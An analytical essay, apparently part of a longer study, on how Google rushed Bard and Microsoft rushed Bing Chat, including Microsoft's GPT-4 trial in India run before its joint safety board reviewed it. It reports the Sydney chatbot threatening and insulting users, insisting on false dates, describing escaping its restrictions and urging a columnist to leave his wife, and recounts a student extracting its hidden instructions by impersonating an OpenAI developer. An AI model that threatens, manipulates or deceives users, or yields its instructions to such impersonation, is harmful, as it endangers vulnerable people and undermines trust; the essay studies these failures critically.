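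Gennai told The New York Times that her reviewers should not have given an opinion on releasing Bard because it was only an experiment. She said that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. The group decided it was appropriate to go ahead with "a limited experimental launch", along with further training of the model, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

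The two sides disagree about whether Gennai made the evaluation milder or more severe, and nobody outside Google can settle this without seeing both versions. They disagree much less about the recommendation against release. Gennai did not deny removing it, and said it should never have been there. In the parts of her replies that the outlets quoted, she did not say whether senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the release. A longer list of risks is less useful to decision-makers if they are not told that the specialists who compiled it advised against going ahead.

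In December, Google's leaders hoped the word "experiment" would make the public more patient. By March, according to Gennai, it also meant that reviewers could no longer recommend waiting. Yet one would expect an experimental product to need more scrutiny than a finished one, since less is known about it.

Other employees had found it harder to object. Google kept the teams working on the new features apart, so ordinary staff struggled to see what the company as a whole was building. It had also introduced guidelines for mailing lists and internal channels where people used to voice their doubts. Google said the guidelines were meant to reduce toxicity, while several employees saw them as a way to police speech. Criticism could still circulate widely, as it did in the note that nearly 7,000 people viewed, but ethics employees told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile.

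### The limited release

Google put tight limits on Bard when it opened the chatbot to the public on 21 March. It offered Bard only in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to its launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023). People had to join a waiting list, as *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023) reported the same day. Google also capped the number of exchanges in each conversation to keep it helpful and on topic. A pop-up window told users that Bard was an experiment and would not always get things right, and a "Google it" button let them check answers on the search engine.

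The launch post warned that Bard could present false information confidently, and gave an example in which it recommended houseplants but got one plant's scientific name wrong. Pichai also warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). In one early answer, Bard called Google a monopoly and favored a government break-up of the company.

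Google also used a weak model for Bard, a light version of LaMDA, the conversational model it had kept from the public since 2021. Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had entered "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He said it was important not to release a more capable model before Google could be sure of handling it well, and that some of the company's other AI products could also have come out earlier.

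Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others in the company believed that new technology improves faster once the public can use it and report problems. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, said he saw positive changes coming out of the code red. Another former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers sometimes struggled to get access to the company's most advanced models and tried out ideas on other companies' models instead.

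There is a serious case that Google released Bard with restraint. The waiting list limited how many people could receive a dangerous answer, and anyone who had read the pop-up had less reason to trust Bard in matters of life and death. Google also could not have learned what millions of ordinary users would ask by keeping everything inside the company, as it had done before. Pichai was among those who held this view, and he told Hard Fork that OpenAI had not been reckless in releasing ChatGPT, because an early release gives society time to understand the technology and adapt.

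Some of the restraint was less cautious than it looked. In his February announcement, Pichai had said the light model needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. That was a sensible saving, but it didn't make Bard safer or more truthful. Google also planned to lift the restriction soon. Ten days after the launch, when he compared Bard to a Civic, Pichai promised to move it to the more capable PaLM models within about a week.

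Google dropped the waiting list at its conference on 10 May, seven weeks after the launch, and announced that it would also put generative AI into its main search engine, according to Fortune (2023). By mid-June, Google was offering Bard in more than 180 countries (Fortune, 2023). A limited release protects people only if the company uses the time to find and fix faults. Google said that it did, but it published no tests that would let outsiders judge how much safer Bard was in May than in March.

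### Bard and the five signs of a rushed launch

The overruled review is the clearest sign of this. Two specialists whom Google had asked to assess Bard advised against releasing it, their manager, Gennai, removed the advice, and more senior managers approved the launch. Her account changes who was responsible and may clear her of acting improperly, since the reviewers' opinion was never binding, but Google still launched Bard against their advice.

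Google also knew of serious defects. Before the launch, employees had reported specific answers about flying and diving that could have led to deaths. A reasonable reviewer would have wanted Google to fix such answers first, or at least make Bard decline the questions. Google may have done either before the launch, but neither investigation mentions it, and the reviewers still considered the chatbot unready even with its safeguards.

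It is harder to judge whether Google cut testing short. Trusted testers had six weeks with Bard, employees also tried it, and the underlying model had been in use inside the company for about two years. No one has reported that Google abandoned plans for a longer test. But the company was moving faster than usual. It had created a faster route through review, and employees told Bloomberg that the pace left too little time to study potential harms. The telescope advertisement is the strongest example of this haste.

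The evidence that Google cut safety staff is thin. At least three members of the responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programs, lost their jobs in the January 2023 layoffs. Bloomberg did not report the team's size, and Alphabet was cutting about 6 percent of all its staff, so the team may have fared no worse than others. A Google spokesperson said the company was continuing to invest in this work. The reassignment of Trust and Safety employees in December is also ambiguous, because people who help build a product can make it safer from the start but have less time to check it from outside.

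Neither investigation recorded any emergency repairs to Bard. Google did not withdraw the chatbot or suddenly tighten its limits, and the change of model that Pichai promised was an upgrade he had planned. The limits Google set at the start may be why. Bard also attracted much less attention than ChatGPT had, so fewer people may have been looking for its worst answers. The hosts of Hard Fork called the public's reaction muted, and Kevin Roose noticed that his Twitter feed was not filling up with screenshots of Bard's conversations.

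## Microsoft's preparations in 2022 and the test in India

Google began to hurry after ChatGPT appeared, but Microsoft had started months earlier. In the spring of 2022, its employees wrote down their worries about a planned chatbot. Over the summer, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. Sometime that year, some people in India using Microsoft's search engine, Bing, received answers from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety panel was supposed to review such models first, but it had not reviewed this one.

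### Warnings in the spring, a demonstration in the summer

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline in less than 24 hours, as Semafor recalled. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later described Tay as the event that made the company work on preventing such mistakes. After Tay, Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton. In 2022 that office published 27 pages on how the company would apply its AI principles to its products.

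According to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Communications Today, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in several documents around May 2022 that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, make people worse at critical thinking and undermine the shared facts that society relies on. These warnings came about ten months before two Google reviewers advised against releasing Bard.

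These objections were broader than the ones Google's staff later made to Bard. A tester who sees a chatbot give fatal advice about landing a plane can ask engineers to fix that answer, but nobody can show with a test before launch that a chatbot will degrade critical thinking, or fix it so that it won't. Such harms are also spread over many people and hard to trace to one product, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation has little reason to act on them.

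Some employees objected more narrowly that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave untrue answers. Ethics experts working on the project also asked what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems but got no answer, according to three people involved. Crampton replied that key people had access to the training data, and that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. The two accounts of who had information about the data can both be true if the ethics experts were not among those key people. Five current and former employees also said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its guidelines on responsible AI.

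Under Nadella, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. When he previewed OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, he asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English characters. "It worked like a charm," he said in an interview the following February. The task is hard, but it does not test whether a model invents facts or produces hostile replies to users, which were the faults that mattered in a search engine. The New York Times did not report whether Nadella had read his employees' warnings by then.

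### The dispersal of the ethics team

In the autumn Microsoft began to break up Ethics and Society, one of its largest technology ethics teams, which trained and advised product leaders on responsible design. In October Microsoft moved most of the members to other groups, according to four people familiar with the team. The few who remained joined the daily meetings of the Bing team, which was racing to launch the chatbot. In December John Montgomery, an AI executive, assured them by e-mail that their work was still vital and that more teams "will also need our help". Microsoft laid them off the following March.

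Reducing safety staff in the months around a launch is one sign of haste, but the October move is only a partial example. Microsoft had not dismissed the people it moved, and Crampton said in 2023 that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics. An ethicist who sits with engineers every day may also catch a problem earlier than one who sees only the finished product. But that ethicist works alongside people who have a deadline to meet, and has fewer colleagues to support an unwelcome opinion. Microsoft also made the change while it was asking every product team to use a new technology, when demand for the ethics team's advice was presumably rising, as Montgomery implied in an e-mail.

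### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a separate check for the most powerful models, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper on its safety policies, written for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, expecting to need a thorough pre-release review well before any law required one.

They agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reaches one must go to the board before its first release or before either company builds it into a product. Staff then prepare a file for the board on how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The file can include results from outside evaluations and from adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The review also covers "capability discovery", an attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft then does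 its own review of the model inside the finished product, where engineers can add filters and other protections and measure whether they work.

The order of the two reviews matters because a model may have abilities that nobody planned for, and a product team that looks only at its own filters could miss them. In its account of the board, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process but did not mention that people in India had used an early version first.

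The paper dates from October 2023, and the rules may have been looser a year earlier. A Microsoft spokesman later said that a "predecessor" of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with procedures dating from 2021 unless the panel had changed its name or form. Some of the people involved in 2022 also may not have considered a small trial a release. But Microsoft has not used either point as a defense, and it did not argue that the test was exempt when it eventually admitted that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

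### What users in India complained about

Microsoft said in February 2023 that "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) added, citing The Verge, that public tests inside Bing began in 2021 in a few countries.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving" on Microsoft's support forum. Gupta wrote that the chatbot had become rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added: "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." It also called a plan to share screenshots futile. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*,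 Willison (2023) highlighted another reply, "I do not need or want your feedback."

Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know that the chatbot existed, and asked whether the post was about a Bing issue.

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but the date makes a hoax unlikely. Gupta described a hostile chatbot called Sidney almost three months before American users of the new Bing reported the same behavior and the name became widely known. Gupta had also provoked the chatbot, swearing at it and threatening to expose it as the conversation went on, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. But a company has to expect provocation from the public, as Microsoft had found with Tay.

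It is less certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Microsoft has confirmed only that Bing's test included some results from an early version of GPT-4, and has never linked particular complaints to a particular model. The chatbot's resemblance to the later Bing, which ran on GPT-4, is good circumstantial evidence that he was.

### How the missed review became public

Almost nobody noticed the forum posts for three months. On 20 February 2023, when the new Bing's behavior was already in the news, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic found Gupta's thread and wrote about it on Mastodon. He thought Microsoft had tried the chatbot in both India and Indonesia. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote the next day that he had at first suspected a hoax, because it seemed too embarrassing for Microsoft to have known in November and gone ahead. Microsoft answered reporters with its statement about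 Sydney and "earlier models". The statement may have been accurate about the feature's origins in 2020, but it left out GPT-4, so readers had no reason to think the test had bypassed a safety review.

That allegation came out in June 2024, when Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April, described the test as an example of safety procedures that rarely slowed anything down. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing being tested in India contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

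Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied all of this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald's version of the article still gives his denial as Microsoft's final response. The denial influenced how people judged the former employees. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers hoping for shocking allegations that they would be disappointed, since Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article was one that Microsoft denied.

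After publication, Shaw withdrew the denial. "After more research," he said, Microsoft had learned that Bing "did run a small flight" in which some of the results came from an early form of GPT-4. A flight is a trial in which some users get a new version of a product. Shaw added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. Kokotajlo had heard the story second-hand, so Microsoft's admission is by far the best evidence that the review came late. It doesn't specify when in 2022 the flight took place or how many users were included.

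The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It reported that Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of "the breach" in India from an employee after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, quoted the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton as saying that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

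Madhyamam also wrote that OpenAI had advised against the test, a claim Kokotajlo did not make in 2024. If it is true, Microsoft overruled its partner rather than just failing to ask. The article is not reliable enough to settle the matter, because it places Microsoft's reversal after the New Yorker investigation, but Shaw had made it almost two years earlier.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

The test came up again in May 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk was suing Altman and OpenAI for allegedly abandoning the organization's charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, most recently on a team that studied how to prepare for highly capable AI, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s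 safety record under the microscope*, she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety procedures that people could rely on the company to follow, although she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk.

Campbell's modest estimate of the danger is easier to believe because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and a more alarming answer would have helped them more. Her estimate could be used to defend Microsoft, since a small trial of a model that could do little worse than insult people is a reasonable place to save time, and the board did eventually approve the test. But Microsoft could not rely on a conclusion the board had not yet reached, because finding out what the model could do was part of the board's job. The later approval also did not protect the people who had already used the model.

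Reports of the trial differ on which model was involved. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a reprint of a Business Insider article, McCauley testified that Altman was dishonest when he said OpenAI's legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review before its launch in India. But OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, so it cannot have been the model that Bing's users used in 2022.

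Business Insider had probably merged two complaints. The Piedmont Exedra reported the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo from that day in court without mentioning India. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, described similar testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that Altman had falsely said lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Those accusations concern Altman's conduct, whereas Microsoft ran the test in India and said the model was an early GPT-4.

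### Why Microsoft did not wait

The summer push and the break-up of the ethics team in October both came before ChatGPT, so it cannot have caused them. The timing of the test in India is a little less certain. Microsoft has not said when in 2022 it ran the GPT-4 trial, and the conclusion that the trial began before ChatGPT's release on 30 November depends on a complaint Gupta made a week earlier. If that complaint was about GPT-4, as seems likely, Microsoft had skipped the review before there was any emergency. Microsoft also had much less reason than Google to fear ChatGPT, because it was an investor in OpenAI, the company that made it.

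Microsoft was not short of money either, and sending a file to the board and waiting for an answer would have cost it a tiny fraction of its cash reserves. If spare money were enough to make a company careful, this was about the easiest case for it to work.

The prospect of gaining on Google is a plausible motive. The replacement effect, which gave Google a reason to keep chatbots away from search, was much weaker for Microsoft because most of its profits came from other products. In the earlier example, a seller that gave up 100 of old profit to launch the new product ended up 30 worse off, but one that gave up only 10 would end up 60 better off. So although Microsoft was as rich as an incumbent, it had a newcomer's incentives in search. The gain would also be largest if Microsoft moved before Google did, which would give its managers a reason to resent delays for review. The evidence for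 this motive is indirect, since none of the published accounts describes Microsoft's managers in 2022 weighing the board's review against a lead over Google.

Alternatively, a team used to running small trials on a search engine may have swapped in a new model as routine, without anyone deciding to bypass the board or even thinking of it. Shaw's mistaken denial suggests that few people at Microsoft knew much about the test. So does a tweet from February 2023 by Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of advertising and web services, which said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases. If so, Microsoft prepared its February launch without taking in the complaints from its own test.

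## Microsoft launches Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft presented the new Bing to reporters at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, on 7 February 2023. Ten days later it limited each conversation with the chatbot to five questions, because in longer ones the chatbot had argued with users and urged one to leave his wife. OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go more slowly. On launch day, Microsoft's executives explained why a company with such a small share of the search market had good reason to hurry.

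### What Microsoft hoped to gain

Bing handled about 3 percent of the world's searches and Google 93 percent, according to Statcounter figures in The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google’s search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), held for investors on launch day, Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows, devices and search, estimated that each percentage point of the search advertising market Microsoft gained would bring in about $2 billion a year. Advertisers had spent more than half a trillion dollars online in 2022, about 40 percent of it, or $200 billion, on search.

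Chatbot answers cost more to produce than lists of links. A Morgan Stanley analyst reminded Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, that Altman had mentioned a cost of a couple of cents per query and that people make 10 billion queries a day. At two cents each, answering all of them would cost $73 billion a year. But Microsoft had to pay only for the small share that came to Bing, and Hood replied that each new user would still bring in more than they cost.

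Nadella expected the change to hurt Google far more. "From now on, the [gross margin] of search is going to drop forever," he said in the interview The Irish Times carried. Gross margin is the revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. He was willing to earn less on Microsoft's search business, which had revenue of $11 billion, for the chance to take some of Google's search business.

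Microsoft had less to lose than Google and more room to gain. Suppose both companies kept 40 cents of every dollar of search revenue, and chatbots cut this to 20 cents. On their revenue at the time, Google would lose $32.5 billion a year and Microsoft $2.2 billion. Microsoft could make up its loss by gaining five and a half points of market share, but Google already had 93 percent of searches and had little left to gain. This is the replacement effect again, which Microsoft's chief executive was describing openly.

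Microsoft's wealth made the plan easier to carry out. A company that earned all its money from search could not have welcomed a lasting fall in its profit margin as a way to hurt a rival. Although financial slack can let a company delay, it helped Microsoft move quickly in this case.

Nadella also wanted Google to respond. He called it the "800-pound gorilla" of search and told Patel, in *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Patel asked whether Microsoft's small share let it take legal and regulatory risks that Google could not. Nadella said he did not approach it that way. Hood came closer to agreeing when she told investors that a smaller player could keep experimenting and learning with its users. The same reasoning applies to hostile replies, though neither Nadella nor Hood was talking about those, because a company with few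 users and a weak brand in search has less to lose from a bad answer.

### OpenAI's warning and the resentment over ChatGPT

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the partnership, that OpenAI had advised Microsoft early that year to slow down its integration of GPT-4 into Bing. OpenAI's team had pointed out that the chatbot would run on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that needed more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* noted that the warning closely matched what users then encountered. In TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, a Microsoft spokesperson did not deny the report, saying that the company doesn't comment on rumors or speculation.

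The Journal's sources spoke after the warning had come true, when anyone at OpenAI had reason to distance the company from Bing's behavior. The two companies were also rivals whose salespeople sometimes pitched to the same customers. It is unclear how the warning fits with the report that a predecessor of the joint safety board approved the first GPT-4 product around the same time. The board's OpenAI members may have approved a launch that their colleagues considered premature, or Microsoft may have made changes between the warning and the approval.

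Some people at Microsoft thought OpenAI was the one that had hurried. OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before releasing ChatGPT, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. According to an Ars Technica report reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response center, some employees complained that ChatGPT was stealing Bing's "thunder". Others thought Microsoft could learn from how the public used ChatGPT.

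Microsoft had about ten weeks to learn from ChatGPT's release. The lessons were probably limited, because ChatGPT's users had reported many false answers but few of the hostile replies that Bing's users soon received. The search team's resentment is more likely to have influenced the timing. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and stood to profit from ChatGPT's success, but its search team wanted the public's attention for its own product.

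### The launch and its demonstration

Microsoft immediately let anyone with a desktop computer try the new Bing for a limited number of queries. People had to join a waiting list for the full version, and Microsoft planned to admit millions of them within weeks. The chatbot could search the web, read the results and write an answer with links to its sources. Microsoft hoped the searches would make it more accurate than a model that relied only on its training.

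Microsoft's own demonstration gave reason to doubt this. Dmitri Brereton checked the sample answers, and *Bing* (Willison, 2023) describes what he found. The chatbot had made up many of the figures in its summary of the clothing company Gap's financial results and its comparison of Gap with a competitor, Lululemon. It gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. It also recommended a bar in Mexico City as "rustic and charming" without mentioning that it was one of the city's oldest gay bars, which many visitors, gay or straight, would want to know.

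Brereton was wrong about one of the alleged errors. He had objected that a vacuum cleaner with a "short cord length of 16 feet" had no cord, but a corded version existed, and Willison apologized. The financial errors were real, and they were more serious than the false claim about a telescope in Google's advertisement for Bard, because people buy and sell shares based on such numbers. Microsoft had chosen the examples itself and could have checked the answer against the companies' published results before the event.

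### What the chatbot did in conversation

Users admitted from the waiting list soon posted stranger exchanges. On 12 February, one asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, although it had opened two months earlier. It first gave the year correctly as 2023, but when the user pointed out the contradiction, it insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. As the argument went on, it wrote, "You have not been a good user," asked for an apology, and provided a button for the user to admit being wrong.

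Screenshots are easy to fake, but Willison thought these were probably real because the conversation resembled many others, including some that the technology writer Ben Thompson had published.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had meanwhile obtained Microsoft's hidden instructions to the chatbot by posing as an OpenAI developer and asking it to print "the full Sydney document". He later asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and found that he had tweeted about the instructions. It called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety", said its rules mattered more than not harming him, and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." It also threatened to report him to the authorities.

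The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist. The timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024) dates his article to 16 February. Roose talked with the chatbot for about two hours and steered it towards its rules and what it might do without them. The chatbot wrote about ways to escape its restrictions, then declared that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

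The chatbot could not act on its threats because it could only search the web and write text. Willison stressed that it was only predicting likely words and had no feelings to hurt. Von Hagen and Roose were experienced users testing it on purpose, but a lonely or disturbed person might have taken the same messages seriously, and a search engine has many such users. The man asking about cinema times was not testing the chatbot when their argument began.

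### Why it happened

Microsoft blamed the length of the conversations. On 15 February it wrote on its Bing blog that after 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or respond to provocation in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. This fits how language models work. A model keeps no memory of earlier messages, so for every reply the software gives it the conversation so far to continue. Once that text contains several angry replies, another becomes likely. Microsoft's instructions, which come at the start, also make up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows.

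Von Hagen's exchange was short, so long conversations cannot be the whole explanation. The chatbot began its reply with "this is Bing", a greeting that its instructions reserved for the beginning of a conversation, so the threat was probably its answer to his first message. The web search may have been responsible. The software added search results to the text that the model was continuing, and these apparently included von Hagen's tweets about extracting the rules, which the instructions described as "confidential and permanent". Given the tweets and that description, a model trained on human writing might well produce an accusation. This is an inference from the published exchange, and Microsoft has not confirmed it.

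The chatbot's instructions are fairly well documented, because several people extracted nearly the same text by different methods. Microsoft had told the chatbot to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and Willison suggested that this line might explain its odd behavior, though that remains a guess. More clearly, the instructions were a weak form of control. Microsoft had told the chatbot not to reveal the name Sydney, but it did so to several users within days.

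People disagree most about the safety training. After reading the hidden instructions, Willison wondered whether Microsoft had relied on written rules and skipped the training on human rankings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly warned that the model needed more training, which partly supports him. But on launch day, Nadella told Patel that Microsoft was using human judgment to align the model with human feedback. According to a later account of Microsoft's work on GPT-4, hundreds of workers compared pairs of its answers, hundreds of thousands of times in all. That account covers the safeguards for Microsoft's GPT-4 products in general, so it doesn't show how much of this work was done when Bing Chat launched.

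Most likely, Microsoft did some training of this kind, but less than OpenAI thought the model needed. Only the two companies could say for certain. A commenter on the blogger Zvi's round-up of the episode complained that neither had ever explained what went wrong.

### The repairs

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. The next day, Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, described OpenAI and Microsoft as racing to reassure the public. On 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. It later relaxed them further, as Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* reported.

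Microsoft imposed the cap quickly, and it probably worked. It would have ended the argument about the film before the chatbot began to scold its user, and Roose's conversation within minutes. But it also removed much of what Microsoft had advertised, since Ockenden had promised investors a chatbot that would let people refine complicated questions step by step. The cap would not have protected von Hagen, whom the chatbot threatened right away. By June, the chatbot had fewer outbursts in long conversations but still often got facts wrong, according to the report that HKCERT reposted.

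Microsoft could have set the same limit on 7 February. The limit required no new research, and the only drawback for the company would have been a less impressive product. When Google opened Bard to the public in March, it capped the length of conversations from the first day.

### Schillace's e-mail and the last ethics staff

These events did not persuade everyone at Microsoft to slow down. In March, Sam Schillace, a technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run just because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks", according to Communications Today.

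Schillace wrote after the launch, so his e-mail did not cause it, and nobody has reported that he spoke for Nadella. On launch day, Nadella had told Fortt nearly the opposite in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*. He said that Microsoft treated safety as a first-class concern while building a model. "You don't think of it later," he said. Schillace's rule makes sense for a misplaced button or a slow page. It works less well for a chatbot's advice, because correcting the chatbot does not undo what someone has already done after reading its answer.

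The few people left on Microsoft's Ethics and Society team after the October reorganization were also still raising objections to the new Bing. They wrote that users could come to depend on it too much, that its inaccurate answers could mislead them, and that people might believe it was human because it called itself "I" and used emojis. Microsoft laid off these team members in mid-March, as the newsletter Platformer first reported.

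Microsoft had dismissed specialists who worked alongside the Bing team and knew its product. Crampton's reply that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics is fair as an account of how many people the company employed in this field, but it doesn't address the loss of those specialists. Microsoft can't have dismissed them because it needed the money. Even a dozen people costing $500,000 each a year would have cost $6 million, which Microsoft earned in operating income about every 36 minutes.

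### Microsoft's case for learning in public

Microsoft prepared before releasing the chatbot. It had created a division for responsible AI in 2019, and it eventually employed nearly 350 programmers, lawyers and policy experts there and in related units. The division was among the first groups at Microsoft to receive GPT-4. Its expert testers tried to get the model to explain how to make a bomb or rob a bank. When one found that the model could convincingly imitate an adult grooming a child, Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards.

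Microsoft then automated part of the testing. It ran copies of GPT-4 on hundreds of computers and had them talk to one another, for millions of exchanges each, to try to provoke improper responses. After each improper response, engineers adjusted the hidden instructions and other settings and repeated the process. They also used classifiers, programs that detect harmful content, to catch bad answers while the chatbot was running.

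In most published examples of the expert testing, the user wants something dangerous from the model. Sydney's users mostly wanted ordinary answers or conversation, and the model became hostile toward them. Even thorough tests could have missed this, because a tester trying to extract a bomb recipe has little reason to spend two hours discussing a chatbot's feelings. The automated conversations could have revealed it, but nobody has reported whether they did.

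Nadella and Kevin Scott's general answer to such gaps was that some faults appear only when ordinary people use a product. In a June 2023 Wired interview, quoted in the report reposted by HKCERT, Nadella said that after he saw GPT-4, Microsoft had to build a "safety harness" before launching Sydney, but that it also knew it could not finish the work in a laboratory. On launch day, he had told Fortt that it was "important not to be in a lab".

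This had worked with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. While testing it, Microsoft found that requests for pictures about covid-19 often produced images of empty store shelves. Some employees feared that these would spread alarm about the economy, while others thought the worry was silly. Scott and Bird released a limited public version and watched the reaction. Hardly anyone seemed to mind, so they left the pictures alone. Without the trial, Microsoft's engineers might have spent time on an unnecessary fix.

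The argument also explains part of what happened to von Hagen. The chatbot threatened him after finding his tweets about its hidden rules. Nobody could have tweeted about those rules before people outside the company had used the chatbot, so no laboratory test would have included that exact situation. A waiting list is a reasonable way to find such faults while few people are exposed to them, and Microsoft acted within ten days.

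The complaints from India are the best test of the argument, because Microsoft had already tried its chatbot on the public there. Deepa Gupta posted the complaint about the chatbot's insults eleven weeks before the launch. Public use had revealed the fault, as Nadella and Scott would have predicted, but Microsoft apparently did not notice.

A company that relies on the public to find its faults has to have someone read the public's reports, and it has to leave enough time between stages of a release to act on them. That applies to Microsoft even though a single angry post is easy to miss among the many a large company receives, and even though Gupta had provoked the chatbot.

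Microsoft also didn't need a public release to find this fault. People from the waiting list had many hostile conversations with Sydney within a few days. If Microsoft had delayed the launch briefly and asked a few thousand of its more than 200,000 employees to chat with Sydney at length for a week, some would probably have run into the same hostility.

### What the launch gained

The new Bing drew a lot of attention at first. Its traffic rose 15 percent, and people downloaded the mobile app 750,000 times in the first week, according to Engadget. In April, Nadella announced that Bing had more than 100 million daily users (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Points to a ‘Generational Shift’ In Web Search Triggered By OpenAI*, 2023), but this included people who used the search engine without the chatbot. By July, people had held more than a billion chat sessions, according to Search Engine Journal (2023).

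Bing gained little market share from this. In October 2023, Nadella testified in the Justice Department's case against Google and admitted that even ChatGPT's technology had not helped Bing's share, according to Naishadham's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (2023). He attributed his February challenge to Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Fortune (2023) called Bing "still a bit player" after Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Nadella had a reason to stress the failure in court, since he was blaming it on unfair tactics by Google. But other evidence supports his account of Bing's share, as Google still handled about nine out of ten searches at the end of 2023.

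Microsoft presented a working chatbot in its search engine about six weeks before the public could use Bard, yet Google kept its position. This counts against Schillace's theory that weeks decide the winner. ChatGPT launched before both and did far better than Bing, but it was also a different product that people could use without changing their search engine.

The potential gain was also small for a company of Microsoft's size. One more percentage point of the search advertising market would have added $2 billion to its revenue of $211.9 billion, an increase of less than 1 percent. Microsoft did not need the money and would have lost little by waiting some months for it.

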